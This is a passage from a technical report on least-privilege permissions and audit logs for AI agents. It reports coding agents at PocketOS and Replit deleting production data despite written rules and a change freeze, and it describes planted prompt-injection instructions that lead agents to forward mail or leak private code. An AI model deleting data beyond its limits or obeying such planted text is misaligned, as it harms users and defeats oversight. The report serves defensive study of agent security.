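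Railway's main fix was a 48-hour delay on volume deletions made through its API, not narrower permissions. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to change their minds, but API deletions used to take effect immediately. Lampson's reliance on undo works best for damage like deletion.

Written instructions also failed. According to Crane, the project's rules told the agent not to take destructive actions unless the user asked for them. Fortune (2025) describes a similar failure in July 2025, based on social media posts by a user named Lemkin. An agent from the coding company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a declared freeze on changes. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. If the agent's database account had been read-only during the freeze, the deletion would have failed.

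In both cases, the agent later wrote an admission of fault, which much of the coverage quoted. These admissions are weak evidence about causes, because a model asked to explain a mistake will generate a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. The record of API calls is more reliable.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In 2025, intruders stole tokens from Salesloft, which sells an AI chat agent called Drift. Drift connects to customers' other software, including their Salesforce databases of clients and sales. Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's explanation that the intruders accessed its GitHub account between March and June, moved on to Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

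*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce systems from August 8 to at least August 18. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on August 20. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected.

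The intruders stole credentials that a chat agent used, as they might have from any other software, and the agent itself didn't misbehave. The case still matters for the choice between many accounts and few, because Drift's customers had each authorized their own integrations, which divided access between hundreds of tokens. That division gave little protection, since one intrusion into Drift's environment yielded so many of the tokens. In the earlier table, a thief gets only one credential, which assumes that the company doesn't store them together.

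Narrow grants did limit the damage in one part of the attack. On August 9 the intruders used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues say the intruders could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organization. A token with access to every mailbox in a company would have exposed all of them.

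The Salesforce tokens exposed much more. The intruders ran queries on customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the results for passwords and keys to other systems. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. So a credential for one system may give an intruder access to others, if people have pasted other credentials into that system's records. A company that kept Drift out of its support cases would have lost less, though it's unclear whether Drift could have worked without them.

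Short-lived tokens alone would not have stopped the theft. According to The Hacker News, the intruders also had refresh tokens, so they could keep getting new access tokens until someone revoked the refresh tokens.

The identity company Okta, a Drift customer, avoided the breach by restricting network access. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that intruders tried to use a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce system, but Okta accepted such requests only from approved network addresses. The token's permissions didn't matter because it didn't work from the intruders' location. In October 2025, intruders began a similar attack through Gainsight, another app that connects to Salesforce, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta again avoided a breach.

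Okta sells identity products, so it has reason to publicize its success, but its description of the control is specific and plausible. CyberScoop notes that many companies don't use address restrictions because setting them up is manual, often laborious work that requires information from every supplier. These restrictions also don't stop an agent from misusing a token on its usual machine, so they would not have helped at PocketOS, where the request came from the customer's own computer.

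### The survey behind "4.5 times"

Supporters of narrow permissions sometimes cite a survey from Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access products. Teleport reports that 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems had an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to the privileges each task needed. Teleport commissioned Eleven Market Research to interview 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025.

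If these two groups included all respondents, the gap between them is too large to be due to sampling chance. Overall, 59% of respondents reported an incident, so about 71% of all respondents would be in the over-privileged group (0.71 × 76% + 0.29 × 17% ≈ 59%). The other group would then contain about 60 organizations, of which roughly 10 had an incident. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would put the true rate between about 9% and 28%, far below 76%.

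The definitions are a bigger problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that only 35% of respondents had confirmed an incident, while another 24% suspected one. The survey also counted automated compliance checks and communication between machines as AI in infrastructure, so it doesn't isolate agents. Teleport's press release says that over-privileged organizations have 4.5 times more incidents, but the figures show how many organizations reported at least one incident, regardless of how many each had.

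Even with better definitions, the survey couldn't show that excess permissions caused the incidents. A company that uses AI for more of its work will probably give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. A company that has just investigated an incident is also more likely to have found that its permissions were too broad, while one that never checks may report neither problem. Teleport says access predicted incidents better than industry, maturity or confidence did, but its press release doesn't mention any adjustment for how heavily each organization used AI.

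In the same survey, the organizations most confident in their AI deployments had more than twice the incident rate of the less confident ones. Teleport suggests that confidence may lead to more incidents. It could equally be that confident organizations deploy more AI, in which case heavier use might also explain part of the gap between 76% and 17%.

The survey is consistent with narrower permissions preventing incidents, but the 4.5 figure is not an estimate of how many they prevent. A company that narrows its agents' permissions shouldn't expect its incident rate to fall by three-quarters. To measure the effect, researchers would need to narrow permissions for some agents but not for others doing similar work, then compare how often something went wrong and how much it cost to repair.

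## Whether the permissions a task needs can be known in advance

A trial like that would also have to count the work that narrow permissions prevented. A company that grants permissions before a task starts can make two kinds of mistake. An over-grant is a permission the task doesn't need, which an attacker may be able to use. An under-grant is a needed permission the company withheld, so the agent has to stop, find another way or ask someone. If companies can predict what tasks need, both mistakes are rare and narrow permissions rarely disrupt work. If they can't, narrow permissions will block work or send people too many requests, and the case for broader accounts gets much stronger.

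Some tasks need permissions that are easy to predict. The reminder job needs the same three every Monday, so someone can list them once. Prediction is harder when a clerk asks the accounts agent to find out why a customer refuses to pay, because no one can tell whether the agent will need the delivery records, the contract or an old email until it starts looking.

### More than one way to do a task

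A task may not have a single set of necessary permissions. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to prepare a report. It can process approved records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan requires access to the outside service, but the report doesn't, because the agent could prepare it locally. A system that grants only the minimum permissions for the second plan will therefore still grant more than the report requires.

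Zhou and Zhang would have the agent consider permissions when it chooses a plan. Suppose π is a plan that does the job well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions it requires, and G is the set the agent already has. The agent should look for a plan where:

A(π) ⊆ G

The agent should ask for more permissions only if it can't find a plan that works with the ones it already has.

Sometimes neither of two plans for a task requires clearly narrower permissions. Suppose the accounts agent can find a customer's address either in the customer database, which requires permission to read customer records, or in old correspondence, which requires permission to read the mailbox. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the principle of least privilege doesn't settle the choice, and the company has to decide which source is more sensitive.

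*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope, which computes the smallest set of permissions for a plan, makes such choices with a cost formula, and that its developers don't discuss whether the answer is unique. It also notes that the human reviewers of Yang and colleagues' 544 scenarios threw out cases where the difference in privilege was ambiguous, so the violation rates from those scenarios describe agents that had a clearly weaker tool available.

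An agent can also explore before anyone decides which permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first, then requiring a separate request for any further permissions the chosen plan needs. The Model Context Protocol similarly recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed. For the unpaid bill, the agent might start with read access to delivery records and ask for permission to issue a credit note only if the goods never arrived. But an agent that reads widely while exploring is more likely to come across planted instructions.

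### Predicting permissions from a task description

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026), by independent researcher Halil Burak Noyan, is the most direct test of whether the permissions a task needs can be predicted. Noyan used 600 task descriptions that a language model wrote for an invented company with six departments. Each is labeled with the fewest permissions the task requires, out of 15 that include reading a database, sending external email and making web requests. Experts who labeled tasks independently agreed almost perfectly with these labels.

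Of the 15 permissions, four are high-risk and count 3 points each, eight are medium-risk and count 2, and three are low-risk and count 1. An agent that holds all 15 therefore carries 31 points of risk.

Noyan tried two main ways to reduce this. A role limit gives the agent everything its department may use, whatever the task. A classifier uses the task description to estimate how likely the task is to need each permission. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, as the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. In the recommended setting, the system grants a high-risk permission only if the estimated probability that the task needs it is at least 80%. The threshold is 60% for medium-risk permissions and 40% for low-risk ones.

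The last row of this table, which isn't from the experiment, shows the score an agent with no permissions would get on the same measure.

| What the agent gets | Average risk points removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Its department's permissions | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| What the classifier predicts | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
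| Only what both allow | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Nothing | 31 | 100% | Every task that needs any |

The measure behind the 84.4% figure counts every permission removed, whether or not the task needs it, so granting nothing would get a perfect score. A classifier that made no mistakes would score at most about 86%, because tasks needed an average of at least 4.36 of the 31 points. (The real classifier left 4.89 points per task, of which 0.53 were over-grants.) Adding role limits to the classifier raised the share removed by 0.2 percentage points, but only by taking away permissions that two tasks needed. Noyan says readers must consider the figure together with the share of tasks left without permissions they needed.

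At that rate, if each of the 20 agents did each of its 5 types of task once a day, about 23 of the 100 daily runs would lack something they needed. With only 100 test tasks, the margin of error runs from about 16% to 32%, but even 16% would interrupt a lot of work.

Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for using such a system to block access in a real company. The system had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed. Its precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the types of permission. Noyan also tested Anthropic's commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5, giving it written instructions and six examples. No setting of either model met both conditions.

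| Model and setting | Tasks missing a needed permission | Precision | Over-granted risk points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, strictest | 27% | 0.941 | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa-large, recommended | 21% | 0.915 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa-large, loosest | 16% | 0.832 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 22% | 0.895 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, same thresholds as recommended | 14% | 0.865 | 0.91 |
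| Claude Haiku 4.5, loosest | 10% | 0.697 | 2.88 |

Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the models. "Read a database," for example, covers both harmless and confidential data, so no classifier can separate the two. This explains the over-grants fairly well, since three broad reading permissions account for 58% of them. It explains the under-grants less well, since they are spread across twelve permissions and Noyan found no simple fix for them. Haiku also had fewer under-grants than RoBERTa-large at every shared setting, which suggests the choice of model matters and a newer one might do better.

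Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list of approved uses reduced both kinds of mistake. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. Noyan would also split database access by sensitivity, although that would give the classifier more permissions to predict.

The experiment also included rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests. When applied after the classifier, these rules removed nothing. Without the classifier, they applied to everything a department was allowed to use and blocked 57 legitimate tasks out of the 600, including 28 of the 90 from the data department. Only one of the 57 tasks needed both permissions in the pair that triggered the rule. Noyan concludes that the system should apply such rules when an agent tries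 to use the second permission, but hasn't tested this.

These results come from one author and one synthetic company, and the classifier was tested on the same six departments it was trained on. No agent carried out any of the tasks. All the task descriptions were legitimate, and Noyan warns that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description". For example, if a clerk pastes in a customer's complaint claiming that the refund requires access to payroll, the classifier may grant it. The experiment suggests that software can rule out most permissions from a task description, but it doesn't show that it can do so reliably enough to block access without a fallback.

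### Letting the scope change during the task

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's plan, so it doesn't have to rely on the task description alone. It groups tool calls by the OAuth scopes that allow them and treats a scope that allows more calls as more sensitive. It then finds the least sensitive set of scopes that covers every call in the plan. Suppose a plan involves reading and sending mail. One scope allows reading, another allows sending, and a third allows reading, sending and deleting. If each scope scores one point per call it allows, the two narrow scopes total 2 and the broad one scores 3, so *MiniScope* picks the narrow pair.

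MiniScope calculates the scopes, so it gives the same answer every time. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set only 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. MiniScope added only a few percent to the running time. The researchers also used it to find six real connectors that requested more access than they needed.

But MiniScope takes its plan from the agent, which may already have read a note planted by an attacker. MiniScope would then compute the smallest set of permissions for the attacker's plan, and the user would have to notice and refuse. Zhu and colleagues also say MiniScope doesn't directly stop an attack that stays within scopes the user has already approved.

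In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) describe Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each purpose. To guard against planted notes, Conseca shows the model only trusted material, such as the user's own request, and not emails from strangers. Ordinary software enforces the policy, and the model gives reasons that an expert can check. The drawback is that the details of the task may appear only in an untrusted email.

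*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows the policy to change in response to such material, but treats increases and decreases in permissions differently. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

1. A language model writes a policy from the user's request. It allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes three more tools, for reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting a message. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
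3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this fools the model into proposing outgoing email, the change is another expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

A language model proposes changes to the policy. An SMT solver, a program that solves problems in formal logic, then classifies a change as an expansion if the new policy allows any call that the old one blocked. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of the changes were expansions.

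Two newer systems limit permissions to single steps or operations. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's tools before deployment and then shows the agent only the ones each step requires. This is meant to avoid both excessive permissions, which help attackers, and insufficient ones, which make tasks fail. PAuth ties permission to the specific operation a task implies, such as one payment to one person.

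A system that blocks everything will stop every attack, so attack results mean little unless they appear alongside results for legitimate work.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Task completion maintained, according to its developers |
| Progent on AgentDojo, first policy only | 39.9% → 2.5% | Also maintained, according to its developers |
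| Progent on ASB, another set of simulated attacks | 70.3% → 3.9% | Similar to completion without Progent |
| MiniScope, simulated Gmail use | Not measured | Confirmation rate of 18–60%, depending on the type of user |
| Noyan's role limits and classifier | Not tested | 23% of tasks lacked a needed permission |

The second row is the most relevant to prediction. A policy written only from the user's request, and never changed afterward, stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the clearly defined goals of many of the tasks. Allowing updates to the policy somewhat improved both security and task completion.

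Progent had an easier job on AgentDojo than Noyan's classifier did, which helps explain why it worked so well when the classifier left almost a quarter of tasks short of permissions. The researchers let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task, so the policy had to predict only the riskier actions. A company could do the same by leaving harmless information open to its agents, though it would first have to decide which information is harmless.

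Progent also limits the values in a call, such as the recipient of a message. Shi and colleagues compared it with a simpler defense in which a language model picks the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest. That defense let more attacks through and interfered more with legitimate work. If the task requires sending mail, the simpler defense has to allow mail to anyone or to nobody. Ordinary account permissions often have the same problem.

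These results have limits too. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a company using current models may gain less. On ASB, most of the policy failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the listing could just change it. Permissions wouldn't help much against these attacks, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel.

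### Asking a person

When a system can't tell whether a task needs a permission, it usually asks someone. According to Zhu and colleagues, some products ask about every tool call, others ask only about risky ones, and many ask once, when the user connects a service. Custom-built agents may not ask at all.

Asking people to approve every tool call quickly becomes impractical. If the company's 100 daily runs each made ten calls, people would face 1,000 prompts a day, which would take more than eight hours at 30 seconds each. Zhu and colleagues warn of decision fatigue, in which people who face constant prompts stop evaluating them properly.

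The usual evidence for this is the 93% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent, mentioned earlier. Parkinson and colleagues take it from *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by John Hughes published on Anthropic's engineering blog on March 25, 2026. The post's subtitle calls auto mode "a safer way to skip permissions", so the figure comes from a vendor explaining why its users need fewer prompts. The figure may still be accurate, but it covers only one product, and people who write code may not behave like accounting clerks.

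A high approval rate also doesn't show that people approve carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and users approve 930. The 70 refusals could include all 10 harmful requests, or none of them, in which case the prompts only slowed people down. The approval rate is 93% either way. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of them people refuse.

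The figure does show that most of these prompts didn't change what the agent did. If a company can identify the routine ones in advance, it can drop them and save people's attention for the rest. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one request, so that a clerk can approve a batch of reminders instead of each email.

Parkinson and colleagues want the explanation in a permission prompt to come from facts the permission system holds, such as the task and the access requested, rather than from the agent. An agent that has followed a planted note may describe a harmful request as routine.

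Progent's test results can depend on what the researchers assume about the user. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of permissions, to imitate someone who always clicks "yes", and only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. No attacks succeeded with a human reviewer, but the researchers assumed that this person knew a lot about security and would reject malicious addresses. The 1.0% result is more encouraging because it doesn't require anyone to pay attention, though the model that proposes changes must resist most planted instructions. Shi and colleagues report that Progent still blocked a substantial share of attacks aimed at that model.

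Human approval is least useful when nobody is available to give it. If the reminder job runs early on a Monday and finds that it needs the delivery records, it can wait for a clerk or skip the customer, and the company should decide in advance which it prefers. Waiting does almost no harm when an invoice is late. An agent that watches a network for intruders may not be able to wait, so its owner has a stronger reason to grant it slightly more access than it needs.

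### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, a system in which an agent starts with very few permissions and can obtain more by itself. The agent must give something up for each addition, and each addition expires. The system wouldn't need an exact list of permissions for each task or a person's approval for each addition. Their example is the coding assistant with access to 50 GitHub repositories.

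| Part | What it means | In the GitHub example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What the agent always has | Reading issues in two public repositories |
| Envelope | The most it can get without a change of policy | Reading and writing code in all 50 repositories, and opening pull requests |
| Ceiling | What it can't get at any price | Deleting repositories, changing settings, or combining untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change something |
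| Lease | How long an addition can last | Up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| Budget | What the agent spends on additions | Up to 600 units, refilling at 5 a minute |

The system charges more for more powerful permissions, at 1 unit a minute for reading and 3 for writing. It then multiplies the total by the factor 1 / (1 − φ) described earlier. This factor is 1.5 when one of the three properties in the forbidden combination is present and 3 when two are, counting any that the request would add.

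Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent already reads issues written by strangers, so it has one of the three properties, and reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute.

In the example, a careful agent reads for six minutes, then requests write access, pushes the fix six minutes later and gives up both permissions. The rate is slightly higher for repeated requests, so the second stage uses 14 units a minute instead of 12. The total is 93 units (6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14). If the agent had requested both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

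The same rules restrict an agent that follows a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. In the example, the agent requests one private repository a minute. Each request raises the charge, and the total climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth repository. The agent doesn't have enough units for a ninth, so the system sends the owner a single request that eventually covers 22 private repositories. An owner would probably find that suspicious, because the job was supposed to summarize issues. The ceiling also blocks the agent from opening a public pull request, even after its access to the private code has expired.

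Most of the protection here comes from the ceiling. The agent can still read eight private repositories, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a leak can take only seconds. The budget limits how much the agent can reach, but it wouldn't stop the agent from using a channel the system doesn't control to send out what it has already read. The design also assumes that every credential goes through the component that sets the prices, and the stray token that the PocketOS agent found would not have.

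The ceiling can also block legitimate jobs, including the reminder job, unless the company removes one of the three properties or the agent's owner approves an exception. An attacker could stop an agent's real work by making it waste its budget.

Charging for access was first proposed for human users. In 2004 a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed risk tokens for access to intelligence documents. Later researchers worried that token budgets would burden users with constant decisions, and that people might spend leftover tokens before they expired. An agent can compare how many tokens its options would use at every step without getting tired. But it has no natural reason to save tokens, so its developers would have to make it prefer plans that use fewer.

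The main attraction here is that the company would need to know much less beforehand about which permissions a task needs. If it put the delivery records in the accounts agent's envelope, the agent could get access to them when a customer says the goods never came, without having that access the rest of the time. The owner would still have to set the outer limits and label the dangerous properties correctly. The baseline could change with experience, with the system suggesting that the owner permanently add permissions the agent keeps obtaining and remove those it doesn't use. The owner would decide each time, and would have to watch for small additions that gradually recreate a broad account.

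The figures in the GitHub example come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, and they say it isn't an empirical result. They also tested cost labels on eight models, but these labels are only one part of the idea. The labels didn't change with the permissions an agent already held, and the agents had no budget.

A test of the full system would also have to find a budget large enough that agents don't keep stopping in the middle of legitimate jobs, but small enough to restrain them. Parkinson and colleagues suggest tuning the prices and the refill rate by replaying records of past tasks, including attacks. This requires records detailed enough to show what each agent did.

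## Whether the log shows who acted and on whose authority

Microsoft describes investigations that stall even though the audit log is missing no entries, because the company using the agent never settled whether it was acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. The investigator can see which tool the agent called, but not who authorized the call or whether it was within the agent's job.

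The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Glossary of Terms, Abbreviations, and Acronyms* (2025), which goes with the payment card industry's security standard, defines an audit log as a chronological record that people can verify independently and use to reconstruct events. For an agent's log, that comes down to four tests:

- Completeness: every action that matters leaves an entry.
- Attribution: the entries show which agent acted, in which run, on whose behalf and under which grant. (A run is one execution of a task, from start to finish.)
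- Integrity: nobody can change or delete an entry without someone noticing.
- Context: the entries contain enough information to judge whether the agent was authorized to do what it did.

Protecting a log from tampering doesn't ensure that it shows who acted. If a company's 20 agents share one account, the company might never find out which of them exported a customer's record, even if nobody can alter the log.

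### What an entry should contain

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | accounts-agent | Find the program responsible |
| Run | run-7f3a | Find the task and everything else the agent did during it |
| User | clerk-17 | Find the person who asked |
| Role and scope | billing-queries, customers.read | Check what the agent was allowed to do at the time |
| Resource | Customer record 4821 | Work out what to repair or whom to warn |
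| Action | Export | Tell copying apart from viewing |
| Result | Allowed, 1 record | Separate attempts from successes |
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC | Put events in order |
| Correlation identifier | c-90b2 | Match this entry with other systems' entries for the same request |

Microsoft recommends all of these except the run and the result. The result is worth adding because a refused request may be the first sign that an agent is following a planted note. Google Cloud's *Package google.cloud.audit*, which defines the format of Google's audit logs, has fields for the permission each request required, whether the system granted it, and how many items a query returned. The item count helps investigators distinguish an export of one record from an export of 40,000.

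The entry should include the scope as well as the name of the role, because a role's permissions can change. If the February log lists only "Reader" and an administrator gives that role write access in March, someone investigating in June may wrongly conclude that the agent had write access in February.

### One export, logged four ways

Suppose someone exports customer record 4821 from the company's customer database at 2:14 one morning. Here is how the database might log the export under four arrangements:

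```
Shared account
  02:14:07  export  customer/4821  ok  account=ai-agents

One account per agent
  02:14:07  export  customer/4821  ok  account=accounts-agent

Borrowed human account
  02:14:07  export  customer/4821  ok  account=clerk-17

Delegated token with a run identifier
  02:14:07  export  customer/4821  ok  user=clerk-17
            agent=accounts-agent  scope=customers.read
            run=run-7f3a  request=c-90b2
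```

With the shared account, the investigator learns only that one of the 20 agents, or someone with a copy of their key, exported the record. The network address may help narrow this down if the agents run on different machines.

With one account per agent, the investigator knows which agent's credential was used, but not what task the agent was working on. Answering a customer's billing query might well require an export, but mailing reminders probably wouldn't, so the investigator can't yet tell whether anything went wrong.

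The borrowed account is arguably worse than the shared one, because its log entry can point to the wrong person. An entry for clerk 17 at 2:14 a.m. could mean that the clerk was working, that the clerk had left an agent running, or that a thief had the clerk's password. This ambiguity is behind the survey finding that 68% of organizations can't very clearly tell agents' actions from people's. AWS warns that the audit trail "collapses" in the same way when an agent takes over a user's role instead of carrying the user's name in a signed token.

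With the delegated token, the investigator can look up run-7f3a in the records of the program that ran the agent. Suppose those records show that clerk 17 asked the agent at 5:50 p.m. to draft answers to a backlog of billing queries, and that the agent was still working through them at 2:14. If one of the queries came from customer 4821, the export was probably legitimate. If none did, the investigator would next check what the agent had read just before the export.

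Even this entry shows only that the clerk delegated a task, not that the clerk wanted this export. The sample token described earlier had no field for a run, so to produce this entry, the company would have to add one when it issues the token, and the database would have to store it.

### Counting the candidates

The difference between these arrangements can be put in numbers. Suppose all 20 agents and all 5 of each agent's task types are equally likely to be behind the export, which gives 100 candidates. If an entry leaves n equally likely candidates, the investigator's uncertainty is:

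log₂ n bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list of candidates. Finding the right one among 100 takes between six and seven such questions.

| What the log separates | Candidates left | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one shared account) | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| Agents | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Agents and systems | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Agents, systems and task types | 1 | 0 bits |
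| Runs | 1 | 0 bits |

Going from 20 accounts to 60, one for each agent on each system, gives the investigator no new information. The entry is in the customer database's own log, so the investigator already knows the system, and knowing it doesn't narrow down the type of task because every type uses all three of the agent's systems. More accounts help with attribution only where they separate agents or tasks.

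Knowing the system doesn't shorten the list for the shared account, because that account gives every agent access to every system. If the 12 systems are evenly divided, only 5 agents normally use the customer database (20 × 3 ÷ 12), and counting only those agents would leave 25 candidates. But any of the other agents could also have done it.

The figures also depend on the tasks being equally likely. If 90% of the accounts agent's runs were reminders and the other four types shared the rest, the uncertainty with one account per agent would drop from 2.3 bits to about 0.7. That drop is of limited help to investigators, because they usually look into unusual events, where the most common task isn't a safe guess.

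Even 300 accounts identify only the type of task. If four clerks each gave the accounts agent some billing queries that evening, all four runs would use the same account and the investigator would have four candidates again. A run identifier distinguishes the runs. For attribution, a single shared account with reliable run identifiers is better than 300 accounts without them. To make the identifiers reliable, the broker or the authorization server should attach them, because an agent that writes its own could copy another agent's.

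### What AWS and Google Cloud record

Both companies' logs can record more than an account name, so a customer can often tell agents apart without creating an account for each.

On AWS, a program usually works under a role, a set of permissions it takes on for one session. Several agents can use the same role. AWS's log, CloudTrail, has a field for the session's name and another for its "source identity", the person or program behind the session. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that nobody can change the source identity during a session, and that it stays the same if the session takes on a second role. When AWS (2021) introduced the field, it said that customers would no longer have to piece together log entries, potentially from several accounts, to find the user responsible for an action.

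The company could therefore put all 20 agents on one role and still separate them in the log. For the export, the source identity might be "accounts-agent+clerk-17" and the session name "run-7f3a". A source identity can have up to 64 characters, and the plus sign is one of the few punctuation marks allowed. The agents would all have the same permissions, so this would help with attribution without reducing what a hijacked agent could do.

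AWS doesn't control the value of the source identity, so if the agent's own code supplies it, a hijacked agent could start a new session under another agent's name. A customer can prevent this with a policy that accepts only certain values from each program. In AWS's example, a user called DevUser can take on a role only by giving "DevUser" as the source identity.

The field also appears only for "most actions", according to AWS, and CloudTrail doesn't capture it when an AWS service acts on behalf of an employee who signed in through the company's directory. For outside suppliers with temporary delegated access, AWS records the supplier's account number in a separate field. That distinguishes the supplier's actions from the customer's, but the number alone doesn't identify which of the supplier's agents acted.

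Google Cloud records delegation as a list. In an example from its *Example logs for service accounts*, a user creates short-lived credentials for a service account and uses them to set up a messaging topic. The log entry contains the service account's name and, in a field called serviceAccountDelegationInfo, the user's name. If several identities have delegated to one another, the list keeps them in their original order. Twenty agents could therefore share one service account and still appear in the log under their own names. If each agent instead used its own permanent key to the account, a reader could generally still tell them apart, because entries generally include the key's name.

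Google can also record when someone creates short-lived credentials, but only if the customer has turned on Data Access logs. According to Google Cloud's *Service Account Credentials audit logging*, customers can't turn them on for credential creation alone. They have to turn them on for the whole identity service or for everything, which adds entries to store. These entries are especially useful for an agent that runs outside Google Cloud, because Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* shows that they include the agent's outside identity.

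Google's own services sometimes act for a user through accounts called service agents, which are unrelated to AI agents. Google admits that it can be hard to tell from the log who a service agent acted for and why. Some service agents now record the original user and the job, but others don't.

An investigator should be careful with the user agent field in Google's format, which contains whatever name a program gives itself. Google warns that it doesn't authenticate this information, so a thief could write "accounts-agent" there.

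### Where the chain breaks

A request normally passes through the orchestrator (the program around the model), the tool and the target system, which here is the customer database. All three may keep logs, but an investigator can easily match their entries only if the same identifier appears in each.

The identifier can get lost at either handover. The orchestrator may call the tool without passing the identifier on, or the tool may receive it but the target's API may have no field for it. If the tool uses its own credential, the database logs only the tool's account, as it does with a broker.

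The investigator then has to match entries by time. Suppose the tool handles 10 requests a second for all the agents, and its clock may be up to two seconds ahead of or behind the database's. Each database entry could match any of about 40 requests (10 a second over a 4-second window). The investigator can still find the right one if only one of those requests concerned customer 4821, but this may be impossible if several agents were working through the same list of customers.

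Handovers between agents cause a similar problem. Ibrahim and Li describe an agent that reads a design document, writes tests and then asks a second agent to submit the code. The document store and the code repository have separate permission systems, and the actor changes partway through. If the second agent starts a run with a new identifier, the trail appears to stop at the handover, so the second agent's record should also identify the first agent's run. Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to prevent all misuse by agents, so they want a faithful record of every event that affects authorization, which people can consult while the agents are running and afterward.

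Microsoft also warns against logging only the model's reply. A reply such as "I've answered all the billing queries" could omit an export that the agent also made. Without the tool calls, the scopes and the target's decisions, Microsoft says, the audit trail "looks present but is useless for forensics".

### Whether anyone could have changed the log

In the Australian Signals Directorate's patching example, the agent deleted firewall logs because an employee told it to. An investigator should therefore consider whether the agent could have influenced each log entry.

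The model's own account is the weakest evidence, as the agents' written confessions in the PocketOS and Replit incidents showed. The orchestrator's log is better because ordinary code writes it. But that code often runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the log. The target's log is usually the best evidence of what happened in the target, since the agent should have no way to change it. It also tends to contain the least information about the task, so investigators need the orchestrator's log too.

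Comparing two independent logs also helps check that they are complete. If the database logged an export under run-7f3a but the orchestrator logged no matching tool call, someone may have copied the token. If the orchestrator logged a call that the database didn't, the database's log may have gaps. In 2025, for example, a security researcher reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could read a file without leaving the expected audit entry, and Microsoft fixed the fault.

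The simplest protection is append-only storage, which allows entries to be added but not changed or deleted. It doesn't protect against entries that were false when written or actions that were never logged.

Another protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same fingerprint. The logging program calculates a fingerprint for each entry e from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

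hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

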